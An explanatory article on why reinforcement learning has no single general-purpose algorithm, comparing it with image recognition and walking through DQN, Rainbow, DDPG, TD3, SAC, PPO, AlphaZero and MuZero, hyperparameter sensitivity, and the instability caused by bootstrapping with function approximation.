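# Why reinforcement learning has no single general-purpose algorithm

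## What does reinforcement learning lack that image recognition has?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions by trying them and receiving rewards. Researchers have used it to play Atari games and Go, control robots and train language models. In principle, RL can be applied to any task with actions and a score, but researchers who move an algorithm from one kind of problem to another often have to replace it, or at least search again for settings under which it learns. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro et al., 2025) calls most RL algorithms "anything but general-purpose".

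People who complain that reinforcement learning has no single general-purpose algorithm are usually comparing it with image recognition, where a newcomer with a folder of labelled pictures can download a standard network, train it with mostly default settings and expect a decent result.

### How image recognition works

Image classifiers are usually trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict the answers given in a fixed set of labelled examples. ImageNet, the best-known such set, has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A neural network passes a picture's pixels through layers of arithmetic to produce a score for each category. The multipliers in those layers, called weights, start out random. Each training step compares the scores with the correct labels, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that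 way. This process, called gradient descent, repeats over many small batches of pictures. The labels stay the same throughout, whatever the network outputs.

The architecture, or network layout, that made deep learning work on photographs is the convolutional network. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, so a layer that connected each of them to each of 1,000 units would need about 150 million weights. A convolutional layer uses small filters instead. A 3×3 filter covers nine neighbouring pixels and has 27 weights, nine per colour channel. It slides across the whole picture, applying the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to the same edge anywhere else. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones and so cover larger regions. The design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels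 are related and that a cat moved to the left is still a cat. These assumptions hold well enough for holiday photographs, X-rays and satellite images, which largely explains why one design works for all of them.

The standard example is ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had noticed that adding layers could make a network worse even on its own training data. On ImageNet a plain 34-layer network put the wrong category first for 28.5% of test pictures, against 27.9% for an 18-layer one. Their remedy was a shortcut around every few layers. If $x$ is the input to a block and $F(x)$ is what its layers compute, the block outputs

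$$y = F(x) + x$$

so a block with nothing useful to add only has to push $F$ towards zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and versions with up to 152 layers did better still.

Little had to change when He and colleagues moved to CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten categories. They made the network narrower and halved the batch size, from 256 to 128. The starting learning rate (the size of each step) stayed at 0.1, and two other main settings, momentum and weight decay, also stayed the same. Only a 110-layer version needed a smaller learning rate, for about the first 400 steps.

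Practitioners still work this way. *WoodBR-Cross* (2026) introduces a dataset for identifying tree species from images of wood, with about 4,900 images in its largest task. Its search for settings covered only three standard networks, three learning rates and two values of weight decay. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model Is Available?* (2026) goes further and trains five different ImageNet networks on chest X-rays with one shared recipe, fixed before any results came in.

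### How reinforcement learning works

RL has no labels to start from. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, a column of three squares with an exit at each end. The learning system, or agent, stands on one of the squares, and that square is the state. The agent has two actions, up and down. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go down", and the aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward. The environment is the whole problem, including its observations, actions, rewards and rules of movement. Its standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

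Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the total from time $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always goes down collects a discounted reward of 1 if it starts in the bottom square, 0.9 if it starts in the middle one and 0.81 if it starts in the top one. These numbers are the value function of that policy, which gives the expected discounted reward from each state.

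Each of the three numbers equals the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next square. The Bellman equation is the same relation for any MDP. In words, the value of a state is the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. In symbols, for a policy $\pi$,

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

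where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, $R(s,a)$ is the expected reward, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in $s'$. A second version gives the value of each action, on the assumption that the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In the middle square, down is worth 0.9 and up is worth 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, because the agent would have to come back. An agent with a correct table of these numbers can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state. That is why almost all RL algorithms involve estimating value functions, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes.

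The agent begins without such a table and without knowing what its actions do. In Murphy's worked run, every entry starts at 0. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it leaves by the bottom, which changes only the entry for "down from the bottom square", from 0 to 1. In the second episode, the middle square gets 0.9 from that entry, and in the third, the top square gets 0.81. Each new estimate is based on an earlier one, which researchers call bootstrapping. The agent also had to stumble on the bottom exit by itself. If it had kept going up from the top square, it would have received only zeros and the table would never have changed. In supervised learning, every picture comes with its correct answer, however badly the network is doing.

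Murphy says RL is the more complicated subject because its framework is so general. An environment may reveal its full state or only part of it, and designers have many ways to represent a policy and to update it from data. He says the right combination depends on the application.

### Settings, seeds and benchmarks

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training, such as the learning rate. RL has all the hyperparameters of supervised learning and several of its own, including the discount factor, which has no equivalent in image classification. The discount factor is formally part of the problem, but Tessler argues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that people mostly use it to keep training stable. They usually choose 0.99, which makes the agent plan roughly 100 steps ahead. Tessler ran one algorithm, TD3, on two simulated robots. On Hopper, 0.99 worked best and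 higher values made training unstable, but Swimmer needed a longer horizon.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, including the initial weights and, in RL, the agent's exploratory moves. When He and colleagues trained their 110-layer network five times on CIFAR-10, the error averaged 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, ran an RL algorithm ten times on a very easy task, balancing a simulated pendulum, and changed only the seed. Seven runs worked and three failed, which he counted as success by the standards of the time. Two years later Tessler no longer regarded such failures as a major issue, but even in 2018 nobody would have accepted them from an image classifier.

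Researchers compare algorithms on benchmarks, which are standard datasets, such as ImageNet, or standard environments. The most familiar in RL are a set of Atari games, played with a handful of joystick moves, and a set of robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, which require continuously varying forces. Fujimoto and colleagues compared the published settings of Rainbow, a common Atari algorithm, with those of TD3, a common choice for MuJoCo. The two use the same discount factor and the same size of memory for past experience. But TD3's learning rate is sixteen times Rainbow's, and Rainbow takes 20,000 random steps before it starts learning, while TD3 takes 1,000. These are the values designers settled on, which doesn't prove that each benchmark requires its own. Still, the contrast with moving from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 is clear, especially since the algorithm changed here too.

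### A "ResNet" for reinforcement learning

Shie Mannor, an RL researcher at the Technion in Israel, put the complaint as a question in a blog post from around 2020. Someone runs an RL algorithm, gets a poor result, tries another one off the shelf and usually fails again. So, Mannor asks in *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, why is there no "ResNet" for RL, something that delivers 90% of the desired performance for 10% of the effort? (His own answer puts more blame on how people define their problems than on the algorithms.)

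The question conflates algorithms with network architectures. The off-the-shelf methods that Mannor lists, including PPO and Rainbow, are algorithms, meaning procedures that collect data and use it to update a network. But he then asks for "a network architecture". ResNet is an architecture, and it doesn't determine where the training data come from or what counts as an error. Despite its name, DQN (deep Q-network) is a procedure for learning action values, and its original Atari version used an ordinary convolutional network.

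Vision researchers share the training procedure and vary the architecture. *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026), for example, follows the training recipe of earlier work so that it can fairly compare a new network with convolutional, transformer and other designs on ImageNet. RL researchers mostly borrow their networks and vary the training procedure. It is possible to change the network without changing the procedure: Fujimoto and colleagues built an algorithm that accepts either images or lists of numbers, and they swap only the network that reads the input. To match vision, RL would need a training procedure as dependable as gradient descent on labelled examples, which a better network alone wouldn't provide.

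Many newer vision systems use transformers instead of convolutional networks. Transformers cut a picture into patches and learn how much each patch should draw on every other, with much less built-in preference for neighbours. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy on ImageNet for a transformer, against 85.5% for the best convolution-based model in its comparison. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of more than 1,500 training runs, found convolutional networks ahead on most tasks. The choice has only modest consequences for a newcomer, because the networks that did well on one task in that study tended to do well on the others.

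Image recognition still needs some tuning. Goldblum and colleagues ran moderate searches over settings for every network they tested. The training procedure has also improved since 2015. The original 50-layer ResNet reached about 77% on ImageNet, and *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) lists 80.9% for later weights for the same design. But the settings seem to depend more on the network than on the problem. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses different optimizers and weight decay for a ResNet and a transformer, but keeps each network's training recipe the same however many categories it has to learn.

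### Carrying over the algorithm or the trained network

"It works on a new problem" can mean either that the same algorithm succeeds when trained from scratch on that problem, which is algorithm transfer, or that a network already trained on one problem is useful on another. DQN achieved algorithm transfer within Atari, learning many games from the screen without separate tuning for each. But Irpan points out that a network trained on one game won't play another, and that fine-tuning it on a new game works far less well than fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet.

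Image recognition has both kinds of transfer, and both help explain why it is considered easy. The wood and X-ray classifiers started from networks already trained on other images, so their short searches for settings can't show how well the same methods would have worked from random weights. The move to CIFAR-10 by He and colleagues is clearer evidence of algorithm transfer, because they trained those networks from scratch. The complaint about RL is mainly about algorithm transfer. An agent that starts from scratch on a new kind of problem may still fail, however much data it gathers, until someone changes the method or its settings.

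In a 2022 newsletter letter, *The Trouble With Reinforcement Learning*, the machine-learning researcher and teacher Andrew Ng estimated how much bad tuning matters. He wrote that poor settings might make training 3 or 10 times slower in supervised learning, whereas in RL "it feels like" 100 times slower, if training converges at all. He also thought that an experienced tuner might get 10 or 100 times better performance out of an RL algorithm. These figures are the impressions of someone who had applied RL to cars, helicopters and four-legged robots, not measurements.

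Ng recalled that supervised deep learning had been just as finicky a decade earlier. Practitioners had to choose the architecture, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the method of setting initial weights and more, and good choices made a huge difference. More robust optimizers such as Adam, better architectures and sound default values then helped, and he suspected that larger networks did too, since each weight matters less in them. He hoped that RL would go the same way, but many of the techniques that RL researchers had invented to stabilize their algorithms added hyperparameters that seemed to him very hard to tune. He also worried that RL researchers mostly shared simulators, while researchers in supervised learning could all tune their methods on the same real data. An algorithm that works very well on a simulated robot may struggle on a physical one, where even two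 copies of the same design differ.

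## Which features of a problem decide which algorithm can be used?

Most RL algorithms are fast because they rely on an assumption about the problem, such as that there are few possible actions or that the rules are fully known. If the assumption is false, the algorithm may learn badly or not run at all. The number of actions is the clearest example, because many algorithms have to find the best action repeatedly.

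### A short list of actions

Q-learning is the method that filled in the table for Murphy's column of squares. After each move it shifts the value of the action just taken towards a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the Bellman equation's estimate of that value from a single move. DQN replaces the table with a neural network. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the network one output per action. A single pass over the screen image then produces every action value, and the maximum is simply the largest of them. The seven games in their tests had between 4 and 18 valid actions.

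The target doesn't depend on which policy collected the data, so DQN can also learn from old experience. It stores the last million frames and trains on random samples from them. Methods that can learn from old experience are called off-policy, while on-policy methods learn only from data the current policy has just collected.

*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combines six published improvements to DQN. One uses separate networks to pick the best next action and to estimate its value, which reduces overestimation. Another replays surprising experiences more often. A third splits each action's value into the value of the state and the advantage of that action over the others. The other three deal with delayed rewards, varying outcomes and exploration. Rainbow took 7 million frames to match DQN's best median score across 57 Atari games, using the same settings for every game.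 But it still works only on problems where the agent chooses from a list of actions.

### Continuous actions

A robot's motor can apply any force within a range. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, like a human arm. If each joint can only push one way, push the other way or do nothing, the arm has $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combined actions. With ten levels of force per joint, it has $10^7$, or ten million.

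The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual Atari network as having 512 units that feed an output layer with one output per action. That layer needs about 9,000 weights for 18 actions, but it would need about 5 billion for ten million actions. A robot arm that made 20 choices a second would take nearly six days to try each of those actions once. The network would also treat neighbouring force levels as unrelated actions, although they have almost the same effect.

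Lillicrap and colleagues therefore trained a second network to propose the action. In their algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), this network is the actor, $\mu(s)$. The value network, or critic, takes both the state and the action as input. Its slope shows whether a little more force at each joint would raise the estimated value, and training adjusts the actor's weights $\theta$ accordingly:

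$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)} \, \nabla_\theta\, \mu(s)\right]$$

To update the actor, DDPG multiplies the slope of the critic's value estimate with respect to the action by the effect of the actor's weights on that action. This works for actions such as forces, which vary smoothly. An Atari joystick has no action halfway between "left" and "fire", so DDPG in this form doesn't suit Atari games.

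DDPG solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same settings. For Torcs, a car-racing game, Lillicrap and colleagues kept the network and learning settings but changed the exploration noise because the game runs on a different time scale. The agent completed a lap in some training runs but never learned to drive sensibly in others.

One weakness of DDPG is that training pushes the actor towards any action the critic overrates. The same bias affects Q-learning, which uses the highest estimated action value. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 even though neither estimate is biased. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proved that, under some basic assumptions,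 actor-critic training also produces overestimates, and measured them in DDPG on two simulated walking robots.

Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), trains two critics and builds the target from the lower estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q'_i\big(s', \mu'(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

The primes mark slowly updated copies of the networks, and $\epsilon$ is a small amount of noise that keeps the target from depending on one overrated action. TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics. Taking the minimum can make estimates too low, but this does less harm than making them too high, because the actor avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error.

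SAC (soft actor-critic) has an actor that outputs a probability distribution over actions. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trained it to maximize

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is, and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much that randomness is worth. The bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives while several actions still look good. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC on physical machines, a four-legged walker and a robotic hand, as well as in simulation.

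Q-learning can be adapted to continuous actions. *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017) describes a method that divides each joint's range into levels and chooses a level for one joint at a time. The seven-joint arm then needs seven successive choices among ten levels. But breaking each action into a sequence changes the algorithm, not just its settings.

### Few assumptions, much fresh data

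Proximal policy optimization (PPO) runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those more probable. It doesn't need to find the best action, so the same update rule works whether the policy outputs probabilities for 18 joystick moves or a range of likely forces for each joint.

The difficulty is that a batch of experience describes the policy that collected it. After a large update it is a poor guide to what the new policy would achieve. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore removed the incentive for large changes. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the action taken at time $t$, divided by its old probability. Let $\hat{A}_t$ be the estimated advantage, meaning how much better the action did than expected. PPO maximizes

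$$L = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a good action's probability from 0.10 improves the objective only up to 0.12, and lowering a bad action's probability from 0.10 improves it only down to 0.08. If an update has moved a probability the wrong way, taking the minimum leaves the full penalty in place.

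Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping, mainly because the unclipped version scored far below the random policy on one task. They also ran PPO on 49 Atari games, using separate settings.

PPO applies to many problems but needs a lot of data, because it makes a few passes over each batch and then has to collect another. Haarnoja and colleagues call the need for new samples at nearly every update "extravagantly expensive" on complex tasks. On Atari, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30 of the 49 games, but ACER, which reuses old experience, had the best score at the end of training in 28. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that policy-gradient methods such as PPO make few assumptions, but say these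 methods often learn slowly and reach lower scores than specialized ones. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes PPO as a standard algorithm, but says researchers often choose others when they want higher performance.

### Search with and without the rules

A chess program can work out exactly what position a move leads to without playing it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which relies on this ability. Its network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. Before each move in training, AlphaZero simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions and that it has tried less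 often.

Training then pushes the network's move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards the proportions $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ in which the search visited the moves, and its predicted result $v$ towards the actual result $z$:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term penalizes large weights. The search improves on the network's first guess, the network learns to reproduce the improvement, and the next search starts from a better guess.

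AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), except for the exploration noise, which Silver and colleagues scaled to the typical number of legal moves. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book about RL and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that an approach to such games could be both general and strong.

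All three games have two players who see the whole board, no dice, and a result that comes only at the end. Despite these similarities, Silver and colleagues had to give up the assumption that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. AlphaGo Zero, the earlier Go program, had used this assumption to turn each training position into eight, but it fails in chess because pawns only move forwards.

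MuZero does not need known rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that AlphaZero's search uses the rules to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of a game. MuZero uses learned networks instead. One converts past observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second takes that state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts the value and the promising actions. The model does not have to reconstruct the screen, because it is trained only to predict rewards, values and action choices. Methods that learn or use such a model are model-based, whereas DQN, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO are model-free.

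MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and beat the previous best system, R2D2, on 42 of 57 Atari games, but Schrittwieser and colleagues configured it differently for the two groups. The board-game version ran 800 simulated continuations per move and didn't discount rewards, while the Atari version ran 50 and used a discount factor of 0.997. Search also helped less on Atari, where scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations, than in Go, where they kept rising with far longer searches. The researchers suspect the learned model was less accurate on Atari.

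### Hidden information and chance

Most of these algorithms assume that the agent can see the full current state. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so Mnih and colleagues gave DQN the last four frames. Lillicrap and colleagues repeated each action for three simulator steps and showed the agent all three images. MuZero received 32 frames on Atari, and in chess it received the last 100 board positions, because some draws depend on earlier moves. When the agent may need information from further back, researchers can use a recurrent network, as in R2D2, which carries a memory from step to step.

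In poker, a player can't learn an opponent's cards by watching for longer. A good player also has to be unpredictable, since opponents can exploit someone who bets heavily only with strong hands. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero doesn't directly address such games. Libratus and DeepStack, which beat professional poker players, used search methods designed for hidden cards.

MuZero's model predicts only one next hidden state for each action, so in a game with dice, its search can't branch over the possible rolls. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions for later work. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) lists one follow-up on this, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*.

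Randomness can also mislead an agent that favors surprising experiences for replay. If an action's reward is random, the agent's prediction is wrong almost every time, so it may keep training on an event from which it can learn nothing more. Rainbow predicts a distribution of returns over 51 possible values, not just the average, and replays the experiences for which that distribution is most wrong. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this may handle noise better, because the predicted distribution can become accurate even when individual outcomes vary.

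Randomness in a problem sometimes helps an algorithm learn. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, but early attempts to apply the same method to chess, Go and checkers were less successful. According to Mnih and colleagues, many people decided that the method only worked in backgammon. One proposed reason was that the dice took the program to a wide range of positions and made the value function unusually smooth.

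### The size, rarity and delay of rewards

Atari games keep score on very different scales, which makes it hard to find one learning rate that works for all of them. Mnih and colleagues therefore counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training. They acknowledged that an agent trained this way can't tell a large reward from a small one.

The scale of rewards changes the problem SAC solves. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged in ordinary RL, but in SAC it makes the entropy bonus count for a tenth as much relative to reward. Haarnoja and colleagues developed a version that automatically adjusts the temperature, which is the weight on the entropy bonus, to keep the average entropy near a target. They report that this largely removed the need to tune SAC for each task. MuZero's search rescales values using the smallest and largest it has found so far.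 The scale of observations matters too. A robot may report positions and speeds in different units, so DDPG normalizes each input.

Rare rewards need a different remedy. DQN explores by sometimes choosing a random action, which seldom produces a long sequence of useful moves. An agent choosing randomly among 18 actions would complete one exact sequence of ten moves about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Real games are less strict, but Hessel and colleagues cite *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must take many actions before scoring. Rainbow uses Noisy Nets, which add adjustable noise inside the network. Training can reduce the noise in familiar situations while leaving it high elsewhere. Rare rewards also complicate rescaling. Hafner and colleagues point out that dividing rewards by their standard deviation can fail when nearly all of them are zero, because dividing by a tiny number magnifies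 the few that are not.

A long delay between action and reward calls for a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1, which lets more errors accumulate. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger showed that a bootstrapped value includes the discounted sum of all later estimation errors as well as the rewards. If every step had an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total would be $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and about 33 when it is 0.997.

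Multi-step targets shorten the chain by adding up several actual rewards before relying on an estimate. In Murphy's example, the reward at the exit spread back by one square per episode, but with a three-step target it could have reached the top square in a single downward walk. A longer target isn't always better, because more of it depends on what the agent happened to do. Hessel and colleagues tried one, three and five steps in Rainbow. Three and five both did well early on, but three was best by the end.

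### Other agents that learn

If other agents are learning too, the environment's rules change from any one agent's point of view, so the same action in the same state can later lead to different results. Stored experience also becomes outdated, because it comes from interactions with opponents or partners who have since changed. Interconnects' *Clarifying RL* gives the example of an algorithm that chooses what people see on social media. Its environment is the users, who keep changing, whereas RL algorithms are normally designed for a stable environment.

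AlphaZero handles this by playing against its latest self, which suits a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Teams need a different method, and *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) adapts TD3's pair of critics for several agents. A centralized critic takes all the agents' actions as input during training, so it doesn't have to treat the others' behaviour as unexplained noise.

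### Simulators, machines and logs

Some algorithms need so much data that they are practical only with a fast simulator. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, generated on 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips. The main Atari version of MuZero used 20 billion frames for each game, more than ten years of play at the normal 60 frames per second.

A robot moves in real time and wears out, so reusing old experience matters much more, which favours off-policy methods such as SAC over PPO. A tight limit on data can also change the best hyperparameters for the same algorithm and games. *CURL* (2020) describes a version of Rainbow with hyperparameters chosen for only 100,000 interaction steps. An Atari agent usually acts once every four frames, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains, so those steps take less than two hours of play.

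In offline RL, the agent can't act while it is learning and has to produce a policy from a fixed log, such as a record of past medical treatments. PPO doesn't suit this setting because it needs new data from each version of its policy. Off-policy methods can learn from the log, but they may overestimate the value of an action that rarely appears in it. An agent that could act would try the action and correct the estimate from the result, but an offline agent can't, so the error remains. Many offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar ones.

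### How different are Rainbow and TD3?

All these features affect an algorithm's settings as well as its design. The comparison of Rainbow and TD3 by Fujimoto and colleagues includes more than learning rates and random steps, but covers only settings the two algorithms share.

| Setting | Rainbow (Atari) | TD3 (MuJoCo) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
| Experiences per training batch | 32 | 100 |
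| Target-network update | Full copy every 8,000 steps | Small change every step, roughly a full update every 200 |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ | 0.00015 | 0.00000001 |
| Steps before learning starts | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Replay memory | 1 million | 1 million |

The target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network, supplies the value estimate in the learning target. TD3 updates its copy about 40 times as fast as Rainbow does. Both use the Adam optimizer, whose $\epsilon$ is a small constant that limits its steps when gradients are tiny.

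Other settings exist in only one of the two algorithms. Rainbow needs a range for its predicted returns, which Hessel and colleagues set at −10 to 10. That range would cut off the values in a task with returns in the hundreds. TD3 has settings for the noise in its target and for how often it updates the actor.

The table doesn't show how badly either algorithm would do with the other's values for the settings they share. Hessel and colleagues tuned Rainbow only lightly because its settings had too many combinations to search. They tried three learning rates, and TD3's learning rate is eight times the highest of those.

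## Why is reinforcement learning less stable than supervised training?

A network that learns values by bootstrapping can fail to learn, or produce estimates that grow without limit. RL researchers added replay memories and target networks largely to make these failures less likely. Rainbow and TD3 have both of these parts, which an ordinary image classifier lacks.

### Two training loops

An image classifier trains on one batch of labelled pictures after another. Its mistakes don't affect which pictures come next or what their labels are, so later batches can usually correct a bad update.

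In DQN, the network's estimates determine the agent's next action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The algorithm adds the reward to the network's own estimate for the new state and uses the sum as the training target. Updating the weights then changes both the actions the agent will take and the targets it will learn from, so a bad update can lead to worse data and worse targets.

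Irpan says supervised learning is stable because its data is fixed and its correct answers are known. He expected to reimplement one published RL algorithm in two or three weeks, but it took six because of software bugs. He explains that when an RL program does no better than chance, the cause may be a bug, poor settings or an unlucky random seed.

With a moving target, training is also no longer guaranteed to converge. Suppose a model has one weight, which is also its prediction. The prediction starts at 1, the correct answer is 1.98 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after 50 updates only about 0.5% of the original error is left. The error keeps shrinking because the answer stays at 1.98. Bootstrapping methods typically don't minimize any fixed measure of error, which Murphy identifies as the root cause of their divergence.

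### The *w* and 2*w* example

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a small example of this failure in 1996. It has two states. The first always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The model has a single weight $w$ and estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. Setting $w = 0$ would make both estimates exactly right.

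Suppose $w$ starts at 1, the learning rate $a$ is 0.1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the algorithm updates only the first state. The target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the error is 0.98 and $w$ rises to 1.098. But this also raises the second state's estimate to 2.196. The next target is about 2.17 and the error is about 1.08, which is larger than before. In general,

$$w \leftarrow w + a(2\gamma w - w) = \big[1 + a(2\gamma - 1)\big]\,w$$

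Each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so after 50 updates it has grown to about 107. The weight also grows this way with any other discount factor above 0.5, and a smaller learning rate only slows the growth. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which uses a similar two-state problem, calls the correct answer a "repelling equilibrium" because the updates push the weight away from it.

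Tsitsiklis and Van Roy themselves updated both states together, choosing the $w$ that best fitted both targets. Each update multiplies $w$ by $6\gamma/5$, so $w$ diverges when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above 5/6. The version with one updated state appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018). The paper takes the phrase "deadly triad" from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's RL textbook, where it means the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning.

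Function approximation uses shared weights to estimate many values, instead of storing each value separately. In the example, raising one estimate raises the other. In a table with separate entries, the first state's value would move towards 0.99 times the second's and stop there.

Bootstrapping puts the model's own estimate into the target. If the target used only actual rewards, it would always be zero, and each update would shrink $w$ by a tenth.

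The updates are off-policy because they don't follow the states the agent would visit. An agent that followed the example's transitions would stay in the second state and keep updating it. Each of those updates multiplies $w$ by $1 - 4a(1-\gamma)$, or 0.996, so 24 of them more than cancel one update of the first state.

Removing function approximation, bootstrapping, or off-policy learning would fix this example, but each is useful. Function approximation handles problems with too many states for a table, bootstrapping lets an agent learn before an episode ends, and off-policy learning lets it reuse old data. The main algorithms make different compromises. AlphaZero trains its value estimates on actual game results, which suits games that end with a clear winner. PPO relies on fresh data, which suits fast simulators. DQN keeps all three and needs other ways to stay stable.

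Even on-policy learning has no general guarantee of convergence with a neural network. Murphy notes that on-policy bootstrapping converges when the estimates are linear in the weights, as they are in the two-state example. But *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network's nonlinearity can separately cause instability.

### How often do values diverge?

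Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. They limited every reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They used the term "soft divergence" for estimates above 100, which had to be wrong.

Divergence occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning. Estimates often climbed above a million, but none became infinite, and they typically fell back below 100. Adding a second adjustable weight to the two-state example reproduced this recovery, with values that first shot up and then settled at zero. The original example therefore proves that divergence is possible, but divergence in deep networks is less permanent than the example suggests.

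Longer multi-step targets made soft divergence less common, as expected, because they depend less on bootstrapped estimates. Replaying surprising experiences more heavily made it more common. Larger networks also diverged more often, although the researchers had predicted they would diverge less.

### Overestimation

The upward bias from taking the highest of several noisy estimates grows with the number of actions. It averaged 0.5 in the earlier example, where two estimates were each wrong by +1 or −1. With 18 actions, as in some Atari games, and the same possible errors, the highest estimate is too high by 1 unless all 18 errors are negative, which happens about once in 262,000 cases.

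Bootstrapping then passes these errors back to earlier states, where they accumulate. Even small biases can therefore contribute to the unrealistic values van Hasselt and colleagues saw.

### Noisy policy updates

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO avoid the maximum. In their basic form, they change the policy's weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + a\,\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{action} \mid \text{state})$$

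where $\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage, as in PPO. The difficulty is that one result says little about an action, because chance and later decisions affect it too.

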